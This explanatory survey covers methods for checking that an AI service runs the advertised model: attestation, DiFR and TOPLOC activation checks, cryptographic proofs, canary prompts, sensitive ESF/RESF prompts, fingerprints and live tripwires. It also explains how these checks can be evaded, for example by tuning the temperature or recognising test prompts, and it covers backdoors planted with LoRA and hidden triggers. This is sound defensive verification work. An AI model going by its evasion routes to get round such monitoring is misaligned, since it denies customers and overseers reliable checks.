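The measurement taken at startup covers the software but may leave out the weights, which the server loads afterwards. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to include them. The provider runs an open-source server program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The customer can read the program's source code and confirm from the measurement that this program is running, so they can trust the hash it reports without the provider having to reveal the weights.

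Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

The customer still has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip can resist attacks that extract secrets from physical signals such as timing. Song (2026) raises these objections in *FlashProve-Next* and adds that the method works only on certain GPUs, not on Amazon's Trainium chips or on TPUs, which Anthropic uses for some of its Claude traffic.

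Attestation also wouldn't have identified the sampling fault that affected Claude in August 2025, because the servers were running the software that Anthropic had deployed. A customer who kept the attestation reports could have seen that the software had changed, but providers update their serving software for many ordinary reasons. Kim and Spafford had the same difficulty with long lists of harmless changes.

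### Recomputing the answers with DiFR

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can instead run the same input through it and compare the result with the provider's. An exact match is hard to get because of nondeterminism. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. The paper's method, Divergence-From-Reference, measures how far a provider's answers depart from the expected ones, allowing for the noise that an honest provider would produce.

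The main version, Token-DiFR, removes most of the randomness from sampling. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and picking the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with its usual softmax probability. The random numbers depend on a seed, a starting value for the random number generator, so two machines with the same seed and the same logits choose the same token.

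The verifier takes the provider's finished answer and runs the prompt and answer through the trusted copy in a single pass. This is cheaper than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. For each position, the verifier then computes

score = max_i (ℓ_i + T·g_i) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

where ℓ_i is the logit of token i, g_i its random number, T the temperature and c the token that the provider returned. If the verifier would have chosen the same token, the score is zero.

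In the earlier two-token example, Canberra had a logit of 2 and Sydney a logit of 1. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the shared seed adds 0.3 to Canberra's logit and 1.2 to Sydney's. The totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the correct output is Canberra. If a provider's quantized weights lower Canberra's logit to 1.85, its total falls to 2.15 and the provider returns Sydney. The verifier records a score of 0.1, the difference between the correct totals.

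Numerical noise in an honest service can also change such a close choice, so one small score is weak evidence. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand using scores from setups it considers acceptable, such as the same model on different GPUs. Over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier.

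Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, with about a million tokens for each setup. The table shows AUCs for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the acceptable setups included different GPUs. These AUCs count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
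| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's abstract gives an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, but that figure covers all false-alarm rates. The 0.977 in the table is more relevant for someone who tests often, and 1,000 tokens is a safer sample. The method failed on the temperature change because ordinary differences between GPUs were as large as the effect. A simpler measure, the average log probability of the returned tokens, detected it. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, Token-DiFR also detected it within a few thousand tokens.

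A provider running a cheaper model can get around the simpler measure by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. In the experiments, this made detectors based on that measure nearly useless. Token-DiFR still worked, because the seed leaves a provider little freedom in choosing tokens.

Another experiment tested a bug similar to the Claude sampling bug. For 1% of tokens, the sampler picked at random from the top two candidates instead of using the model's probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not distinguish this bug from normal variation. When the researchers counted only the most extreme scores, they separated the buggy service perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Operators therefore need to track more than one summary of the scores, because an average suits changes that affect every token, while a count of extreme scores suits rare changes.

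The other version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. The provider compresses the activation for a token into a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides know, and sends them with the answer. The verifier compresses the trusted copy's activation the same way and measures the distance between the two results. Activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same, so each token gives more evidence. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 when false alarms had to stay below 1%.

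Matching activations show only that the right model processed the text. A provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and send valid activations. The check removes the financial reason to cheat, since the provider has to pay to run the genuine model anyway, but it would not stop someone who wanted to tamper with the answers.

In November 2025 the researchers used Token-DiFR to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, so that no seed was necessary, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A hash of the weights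 would not have revealed these prompt differences. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

The noise allowance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit by matching the GPU type, software, number format and batch size, except with some quantized models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. A provider that logged the batch size for each step could therefore offer a pass-or-fail check that doesn't let a cheater pass off changes as noise.

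All of these checks need a copy of the weights. Song points out that the verifier also needs the full input, including any hidden system prompt, and the seed when the temperature is above zero. Customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT have none of these. The developer can use DiFR to monitor its own servers, and a regulator could do the same if the developer gave it a copy of the weights, but customers can use only tests that require nothing more than samples of output.

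### TOPLOC and cryptographic proofs

TOPLOC, an earlier method, also has the provider send a compressed record of its activations. It keeps the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for small changes and say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. When they trained a detector on TOPLOC's data for each case, it worked well but needed more data than their own method, Activation-DiFR. To detect an 8-bit cache across different GPUs with an AUC of 0.999, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

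*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that paid outside contributors to generate text on their computers and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The project could also check only a random sample, since contributors didn't know which pieces it would choose. But as *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes, the verifier still needs the weights and a lot of GPU memory.

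A cryptographic proof of inference removes that requirement. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights, much as a hash does. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

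The difficulty is that producing a proof takes much longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. Solberg (2026) reports that *Sable* is much faster, with one GPU proving the processing of 4,096 tokens by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs also leak a little information, and about 20,000 of them are enough to expose a closed model's weights, so they suit open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but Song puts its proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

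Both systems prove the behaviour of a substitute model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and software. The substitute is not identical to the original. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, its most likely token matched the original Qwen model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider that wants to offer exact proofs must therefore serve customers the substitute.

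Song proposes to leave the provider's normal model in place and prove only a random sample of its computation, allowing for rounding error within set limits. The commitment would include the hidden system prompt and sampling rule, so the proof would cover changes that a hash of the weights misses. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass.

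## How do canary prompts, known-trigger checks and tripwires work?

Customers of a closed model can test only samples of its output. The simplest test is to send the same questions regularly and see whether the answers change. Almost any question can serve as a canary prompt, but different questions detect different changes. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked several models to write a random string of four digits. Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat always answered "4529" with its default system prompt, and "8273", "4567" or "2341" with certain others, so one request would have revealed those changes of system prompt. The same question would not have revealed a swap between Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B, because all three always answered "1234".

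### Building a canary set

A useful set of canary prompts mixes several kinds. Some should come from the customer's own work, since changes in those answers are the most likely to matter. Others should cover areas where the model's behavior can change separately, such as long inputs, other languages, code, and requests close to what the model refuses. If the questions have right answers, those answers should differ from question to question, to avoid the mistake of the 2023 prime-number test.

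The tester next records the reference by sending each prompt many times, on several days and at different hours, because a busy service may use other servers and larger batches. Storing the full answers as well as the scores lets the tester rescore them if the scoring rule turns out to be faulty, as when formatting marks around GPT-4's code made working programs look broken.

The tester should fix every setting that the service allows, including the version name, system prompt, temperature, top-p and length limit. A temperature of zero removes most random variation, but testing at one temperature isn't enough. In December 2024, Anthropic found a fault in which the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. A set of prompts run only at temperature 1 could have missed it. Part of the set should use the same settings and route to the model as real users.

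Then the tester needs a rule for comparing answers. Exact matching suits short answers at temperature zero. For longer ones, a score works better, such as the share of correct answers or, with grey-box access, the log probability of a particular token. Some changes show up only when answers are graded for a property such as refusal, flattery or a missing warning. A second model can do the grading, but if its provider updates it, the tested model will seem to have changed. The tester can check for this by regrading some stored answers on each run, because their grades should stay the same.

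The alarm threshold should be set from test runs on the unchanged service. Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts 20 times, and in each run between 46 and 50 answers match the usual ones. The tester then raises the alarm when fewer than 46 match. If nothing changes, the next run is no more likely than any of the first 20 to be the lowest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. That is tolerable for a monthly test, but an hourly one could produce 417 false alarms a year. With 999 baseline runs, the same rule would lower that limit to about nine a year. Requiring a second failed run also reduces false alarms, but it delays the alarm and may miss a brief fault.

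If a threshold is loose enough that noise doesn't trigger it, real faults may not trigger it either. The tester can check this by running the prompt set on a model or service known to be different, such as a quantized copy of an open-weight model or the same service with an edited system prompt. After its 2025 incidents, Anthropic similarly developed evaluations that more reliably separate working implementations from broken ones.

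When a run fails, the tester should first repeat it and check their own setup, since a new client library or prompt template can also change the answers. Repeating the test from another account, region or platform may show that the problem affects only some servers. If every answer has become shorter, a changed system prompt or length setting is a likely cause, while new refusals on a single topic suggest a filter.

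### Why close calls make better tests

A canary prompt is much more sensitive to small changes when two answers are almost equally likely. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a poor choice because a capable model will answer it correctly before and after nearly all such changes. Suppose a change to the weights raises the logit of the second most likely token by 0.05. If the two leading tokens were tied and had no competitors, the second token's probability at temperature 1 would rise from 50% to 51.2%. If the first token's logit were 5 higher than the second's before the change, the second token's probability would rise only from 0.67% to 0.70%.

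A small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ/T, where T is the temperature, so the effect is largest when p is one half. Tied prompts have an even greater advantage at temperature zero, where the smallest change in a logit can break a tie, but a token whose logit leads by 5 is still chosen after any change smaller than 5. Chauvin and colleagues proved in 2026 that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect with tied prompts, which they call Border Inputs, and nearly impossible to detect with prompts that have a single clear winner.

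Researchers first built sensitive test inputs for image classifiers. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and later wants to know whether the service still runs it unaltered. The customer starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels in small steps to increase

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²

where f is the model's output for image x and W is the set of weights of interest. S is large when a slight change in the weights would alter the output a lot. The customer stops before the image looks strange, stores the correct label, and later sends the image to the service to see whether the label is still the same.

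One image can't test every weight. Each weight multiplies the output of a neuron, and if that output is zero for an image, the weight can change without affecting the result. He and colleagues therefore chose images that together activated as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten images activated 80.5% of the 4,096 targeted neurons.

They tested the method on a traffic-sign classifier that they had altered to misread stop signs. When they used two of the specially made images, at least one label changed in 99.97% of trials, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. The method produced no false alarms, because an image classifier gives the same output for the same image every time. But it couldn't tell tampering from a legitimate update, so the owner had to make new images after each update. According to *SDBF*, later methods that placed test inputs near a decision boundary detected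 tampering clearly better than gradient-based methods like this one.

### ESF and RESF

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, adapted sensitive inputs to language models, which don't give the same answer every time. A model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation vector, h, by a weight matrix, W. Changing W by ΔW changes the logits by ΔW·h, so the same change to W has a larger effect when h is longer. The method adjusts a prompt's tokens to make h as long as possible. Bai and colleagues argue that this also makes the prompt more sensitive to changes in earlier layers, and a test on a small Qwen model supported this. Making one prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about five minutes on two GPUs.

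To account for random sampling, the owner records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt. A first token outside this list triggers an alert. If the service samples only from its top 50 tokens, the unchanged model can't produce such a token.

Several of the same researchers soon published a second method. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, look for prompts whose answers are stable now but would change quickly if the weights did. They measure stability by entropy, written H, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability, and adjust the prompt to increase

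J(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖ − λH(x)

The first term is the sensitivity of the entropy to the weights. The second penalises a prompt whose answer already varies, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty favours stable prompts over tied ones, so this approach strikes a different balance between missed changes and false alarms from the advice to use tied prompts. A stable prompt can still be a good detector if a small change in the weights changes its logits a lot.

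RESF sends each prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules. The first raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears sooner than chance would explain. The second compares the frequencies of the listed tokens with those the original model could produce at various temperatures, so a lower temperature alone shouldn't trigger this rule.

Both papers tested open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across five models.

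| Change | ESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72.0–100% | 100% | 75.3–87.7% | Over 99.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56.2–80.0% | 99.8–100% | 32.0–64.1% | 97.8% to over 99.9% |
| Backdoor added with LoRA | 62.8–86.6% | 99.8–100% | 34.9–55.0% | 96.4% to over 99.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43.4–66.2% | 99.2–100% | 37.9–82.3% | 97.0% to over 99.9% |

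The prompts detected these backdoors without containing the triggers, because the fine-tuning that added each backdoor also changed the answers to sensitive prompts. Ordinary prompts detected backdoors much less often. On the smallest Qwen model, one ordinary prompt with RESF's alarm rules detected a LoRA backdoor 14.2% of the time, compared with 42.3% for one RESF prompt. Hu and colleagues also tried the 2018 method on language models, where the method often raised false alarms because random sampling changed the answers of unaltered models.

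Some results for five prompts are hard to explain. ESF raises the alarm if any prompt gives an unexpected token, so adding prompts should never reduce false alarms. Yet when the service sampled from its top 100 tokens, the reported false-alarm rate fell from 11.2% with one prompt to 2.8% with five. In RESF, the lowest detection rate for LoRA fine-tuning with one prompt was 32%. If any one prompt could raise the alarm, five random prompts with that rate would detect the change about 85% of the time, but the paper reports 97.8%. Pooling the evidence from all five prompts might account for this, but Hu and colleagues describe a separate test for each prompt. These unexplained results are a reason for anyone adopting either method to measure its error rates on their own model.

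The optimised prompts are also gibberish. Ordinary text of the same length had a perplexity of about 20 on one model, while ESF's prompts had a perplexity of over 5 million. When Bai and colleagues required more natural wording, the detection rate in one test was only 27.6% with one prompt, but 93.4% with five. Natural wording is still valuable because a provider that recognises test prompts can handle them differently from other prompts.

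Only someone with the weights can construct these prompts, but anyone can use them. Both papers assume that the model's owner makes them and a trusted third party distributes them. A customer of a closed model has to find sensitive prompts by trial and error, unless the developer supplies some.

### Responses that should still be there

A known-trigger check can test for a response that should persist. Model developers often plant such responses so they can prove ownership if someone steals a model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes Instructional Fingerprinting, a 2024 method in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a few secret prompt-response pairs. Later, the developer sends the secret prompts to a suspicious service and checks whether it returns the planted responses.

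Scalable Fingerprinting (2025) plants far more pairs. The version tested in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) has 1,024, which attach particular wrong answers to general questions. For instance, when asked for the official language of Germany, the model answers "Deutsch". *UTF*, by Cai, Yu and colleagues, uses tokens that the model barely learned in training. *MergePrint* (2025) describes planted responses meant to survive when someone merges the stolen model with another.

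Ownership fingerprints are meant to be robust, because a thief will probably fine-tune the model, and the planted response is useless as evidence if fine-tuning removes it. That robustness makes them a poor test for small changes. A provider could fine-tune, quantize or backdoor the model, and it might still return "Deutsch". ESF's prompts are fragile by design, so that a small edit changes the answer. If an ownership fingerprint is still present, the service is probably running the same model or a descendant of it, and matching answers to ESF's prompts add some evidence that nobody has altered the weights.

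A missing response is ambiguous. An ordinary update might have removed the planted response, or a filter might have blocked the strange prompt. Fingerprinting methods aim to be robust but don't always succeed. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* presents its own method as robust and hard to spot, in contrast to Instructional and Scalable Fingerprinting.

TRAP produces a distinctive response without altering the model. The owner picks a random number, say 3141, and asks the model for a random four-digit string. An algorithm then adds seemingly meaningless tokens to the request and changes them over 1,500 steps to make the model more likely to answer "3141". The algorithm excludes digits and number words from those tokens because they could lead other models to the same answer. Without this filter, other models gave the target number up to 3.8% of the time for one set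 of prompts.

With four-digit targets, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the right number in 95.2% of valid answers, while the false-positive rate for other models was 0.2%. Five-digit targets reduced the false-positive rate to 0.001%, but Llama-2-7B-chat then gave the right number only 76.8% of the time. A larger Llama model trained on the same data never gave the target number for prompts that worked on the smaller one.

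Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP to identify a model even after minor changes. At temperatures below 1, the model returned the target number at least 81% of the time, and changing top-p never reduced the rate below 90%. Some system prompts prevented the response. The robustness tests varied the sampling settings and system prompt but not the weights, so they don't show how light fine-tuning would affect TRAP. If the number disappeared, a customer would have reason to investigate but couldn't conclude that the provider had swapped the model.

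### Responses that should stay gone

Developers can also use a known trigger to confirm after each update that a repair still works. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor survived retraining, so one clean result just after a repair isn't enough. The check should also include variants of the trigger, such as different capitalization, a paraphrase or a new position in the text, because the repair may have suppressed the backdoor only for the exact wording that the developer tested.

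The same approach works for ordinary bugs. When Anthropic removed its December 2024 workaround, repeated tests for the original symptom might have caught the underlying bug. But the bug was intermittent and depended even on which operations ran before and after it, so a single test on an idle server could easily have passed.

The number of clean results limits what the developer can conclude. If a bad response occurs with probability r on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing none in 100 attempts is (1 − r)^100, which is 5% when r is 2.95%. After 100 clean attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the response occurs less than about 3% of the time. A service that answers a million similar requests a day could still give nearly 30,000 bad answers daily.

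### Tripwires on live traffic

An operator who sees real answers can supplement test prompts with tripwires on live traffic. Each tripwire specifies a condition to watch, a threshold and a response. Anthropic's 2025 tests for unexpected characters are part of its deployment process, but the same condition could also be a tripwire on live answers. The first row below shows one possible version, and the thresholds in the table are illustrative.

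| Condition | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to English prompts contain Thai or Chinese characters | 25 in an hour's sample of 100,000 answers | Return traffic to the previous version |
| The system prompt that reaches the model differs from the approved one | One request | Take the server out of service and call an engineer |
| The router sends ordinary requests to servers meant for another version | 0.1% of requests in ten minutes | Undo the latest routing change |
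| The model refuses more often than it did last week | Twice the usual rate for an hour | Have someone read a sample of the refusals |

Some answers will contain such characters because, for instance, a user asked for a translation. Suppose this normally happens in 10 of every 100,000 answers. If the cases are independent, chance alone will produce 25 or more in about one of every 21,000 hours. An operator who checks every hour would get a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If a fault then corrupts another 0.03% of answers, the expected count rises to 40, and the tripwire goes off in the first full hour more than 99% of the time.

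This works because the operator can examine far more answers than a customer could afford to request. It also depends on a symptom that a program can recognise, and a programming answer that is only somewhat worse has no such symptom. Changes in traffic can also cause false alarms. For example, a new customer whose users ask for many translations would raise the first count even though the service is fine. Operators should therefore compare a new version with an old one that is serving similar requests at the same time.

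Setting the threshold and response in advance prevents arguments about them during an incident. A rule about how much concern should stop a release might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when its expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o. Automatically restoring the previous version makes sense when that version is ready to run and the alarm is reliable. For a vaguer signal, such as the refusal rate, a person should look first. In either case, the operator should save the relevant requests, settings and server records before reversing the change, because reversing it may erase the evidence.

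### How many prompts are enough?

Some changes affect every request slightly, and sensitive prompts are the best way to find them. Other changes leave most requests untouched, so the problem is to send a request that the change affects. If a change affects a share p of requests, and a tester draws n prompts independently from the same kind of traffic, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − (1 − p)^n

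The following table applies the formula to shares from the incidents at Anthropic.

| Share of requests affected | Chance that 100 prompts include one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Sonnet 4 misrouting, worst hour) | Over 99.9% | 18 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 misrouting, at first) | 55% | 373 |
| 0.18% (peak on Amazon Bedrock) | 16.5% | 1,663 |
| 0.03% (hidden safeguards in Fable 5) | 3% | 9,985 |

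A daily set of 100 prompts would probably include a misrouted request within the first few days of the Sonnet 4 fault. If a change affected only 0.03% of requests, the same set would take about 100 days to reach a 95% chance of including an affected one. Both estimates are optimistic because they rely on assumptions that often fail.

An affected request may still get a normal-looking answer, as when Claude recovers from an isolated mistake. If 0.03% of requests are affected and only one in ten of those produces a visible difference, the share with a visible difference is 0.003%, and a 95% chance of seeing one requires almost 100,000 prompts. Distinguishing a single odd answer from normal variation also usually takes repeated requests.

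Requests may not be independent either. Anthropic's routing, for instance, was sticky, meaning that later requests were likely to go to the same server as earlier ones. If a tester put 100 prompts into one conversation and they all went to the same server, the chance of hitting a fault that affects 0.8% of servers would be 0.8%, not the 55% expected from independent requests. Starting a new conversation for each prompt reduces this problem, and using several accounts and regions reduces it further. Repeating one prompt can be useful if the fault varies between servers or batches, but it adds nothing if the fault depends on the subject of the request.

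Canary prompts usually don't resemble the full traffic. If a shop tests only questions about deliveries, the Fable 5 safeguards might affect none of its prompts, and then no number of prompts of that kind would detect them. Someone who suspected a restriction on chip design could do far better with 20 questions about chip design than with 10,000 typical requests, if they had answers from an unrestricted model to compare against.

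In an extreme case, an attacker's backdoor might respond only to a secret sequence of eight tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^40 such sequences, so a prompt drawn from ordinary traffic will almost certainly not contain the right one. The weight changes that created the backdoor may still alter the model's output on a sensitive prompt, as in the ESF experiments, but that would show only that the model had changed. Finding the trigger requires a search designed for the purpose, usually with access to the weights.

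## How can repeated sampling tell a changed model from random variation?

A new answer to a canary prompt is evidence of a change only if the unchanged model would rarely have given it. Most services choose tokens at random, so different answers are normal, and some variation remains even at temperature zero. In the test described earlier, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt at temperature zero, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000. A tester who compared one stored answer with one new answer from that unchanged service would therefore see a difference at least 92% of the time.

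### Why answers vary at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that test and traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets zero because rounding has removed the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

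A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice usually gets exactly the same numbers. People often attribute random variation to a GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results as they arrive, but Thinking Machines found that this seldom happens when a language model generates text.

The number of requests in each batch depends on how busy the service is. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums alone. With a small one, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all in use, which changes the order of addition. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

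The Qwen test used the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". One small difference can then lead to others. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of the normal 26 in a speed test on a smaller model.

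According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, such numerical differences, including those between GPUs, matter most in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and even the model's accuracy. Canary prompts with short answers therefore give more consistent results. The Feynman answers, for example, were identical for their first 102 tokens.

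### How much one answer is worth

In the earlier two-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of "Sydney" answers from 27% to 38%. A single "Sydney" is hardly any evidence of this change, because it is only 1.4 times as likely after the change as before it. In 100 answers, the expected number of Sydneys is about 27 before the change and 38 after it. The unchanged model would produce 38 or more only about 1% of the time.

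Detecting smaller changes requires far more answers. The light fine-tuning in the same example raised Canberra's probability from 73.1% to 74.1%. To detect this increase four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester would need about 32,000 answers from each version.

Longer answers contain more information, but a single one can still be too little to detect a change. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples from each version. The classifiers labelled between 48.7% and 51.7% of answers correctly, which is no better than chance. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same approach when the answers came from different models. So one answer may be enough to reveal a complete swap, while detecting quantization requires a large set of answers.

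### A permutation test on eight answers

Comparing two sets of answers is a two-sample problem. The tester starts from the null hypothesis that P, the distribution of answers from the reference, equals Q, the distribution from the current service. They then measure how different the two sets of answers are and calculate the p-value, which is how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if the hypothesis were true. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance, often 5%. This level is also the test's false-alarm rate.

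A permutation test finds the p-value by shuffling the data. Suppose a customer saved four answers to a canary prompt last month and collects four more today. Their lengths in words are:

| When | Lengths | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 12, 14, 15, 17 | 14.5 |
| Today | 16, 19, 20, 22 | 19.25 |

The averages differ by 4.75 words. If the service hasn't changed, any four of the eight answers could just as easily have been today's. The customer computes the difference in averages for each of the 70 ways to choose four answers from eight. Four of these give a gap of at least 4.75 words in either direction: the actual grouping, the grouping with 16 and 17 exchanged, and the same two with the dates reversed. The p-value is 4/70, or 5.7%, so the customer doesn't raise an alarm at the 5% level.

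That doesn't show that P = Q. With only four answers on each side, even the most extreme grouping has a p-value of 2.9%, so the test will miss many real changes. With ten on each side there are 184,756 groupings, so software usually tries a random selection of them.

The method works for distributions of any shape, but it assumes that the labels are interchangeable if the service hasn't changed. If the customer collected last month's answers at night and today's at noon, a difference in batch sizes could trigger a false alarm. So could sticky routing, if it sent all the requests for one set of answers to the same server. The choice of measurement also limits what the test can find. For example, a test of average length would miss a model that started refusing requests if its refusals were as long as its usual answers.

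### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies the two-sample approach to the full text of answers. The user picks prompts typical of a task, samples several answers to each from both a reference and the service being tested, and compares the two collections. The reference can be a local copy of an open-weight model or the same service at an earlier date, so customers of closed models can use the method too.

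They measured the difference with Maximum Mean Discrepancy, or MMD, which compares how similar answers are within each collection with how similar they are across the two:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service to the same prompt, E is an average, and k is a kernel, which measures similarity. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ.

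Suppose the reference answers are "It is Canberra" and "It was Canberra", the service's are "That is Canberra" and "That was Canberra", and each word is a token. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the service's two. The four pairs with one answer from each collection match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both collections had come from the same distribution, it would be zero on average. The tester then uses shuffling to decide whether the value is too large to be due to chance. Someone with a local copy of the model can instead draw many pairs of collections from it and see how large the MMD gets when nothing has changed.

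This kernel can't detect every difference, because it compares each position separately. If one model answers "heads heads" and "tails tails" equally often, and another answers "heads tails" and "tails heads" equally often, both produce "heads" half the time in each position, so the MMD between them is zero. An exact-match kernel, which counts only identical answers, could distinguish them, and with enough data it would detect any difference. But long answers are rarely identical, even from the same model. With ten completions per prompt, the position-by-position kernel detected 4-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B 93% of the time, while the exact-match kernel detected it about 5% of the time, no better than its permitted false-alarm rate.

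In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, 50-token completions and an average of ten completions per prompt. A test's power is the probability that it detects a change that has really happened. Across the models and changes, the median power was 77.4%, but individual results ranged widely:

| Model | Watermark added | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization | No change (false alarms) |
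|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

A watermark is a deliberate bias in token choice that lets the provider recognise its own text. Using about 250 completions, the test detected 8-bit quantization of the 70-billion-parameter Llama every time, although classifiers learned nothing useful from single answers by a similar model. The test failed to detect the same kind of change in Gemma.

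The test also detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time.

Most APIs return text without marking the tokens, so an outside tester usually has to compare answers character by character. This weakens the test. Its power to detect 4-bit quantization of Llama 3 8B fell from 93% to 38%, but rose to 100% with 50 completions per prompt.

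### An audit of 31 Llama services

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They counted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of each model's weights as genuine, and rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if they rejected it in at least half of the repetitions. They also tested the smaller models on programming problems and chat questions. The most expensive test cost 93 cents. Running it every hour would cost about $8,100 a year, so cheaper tests based on log probabilities or single tokens are attractive for routine monitoring.

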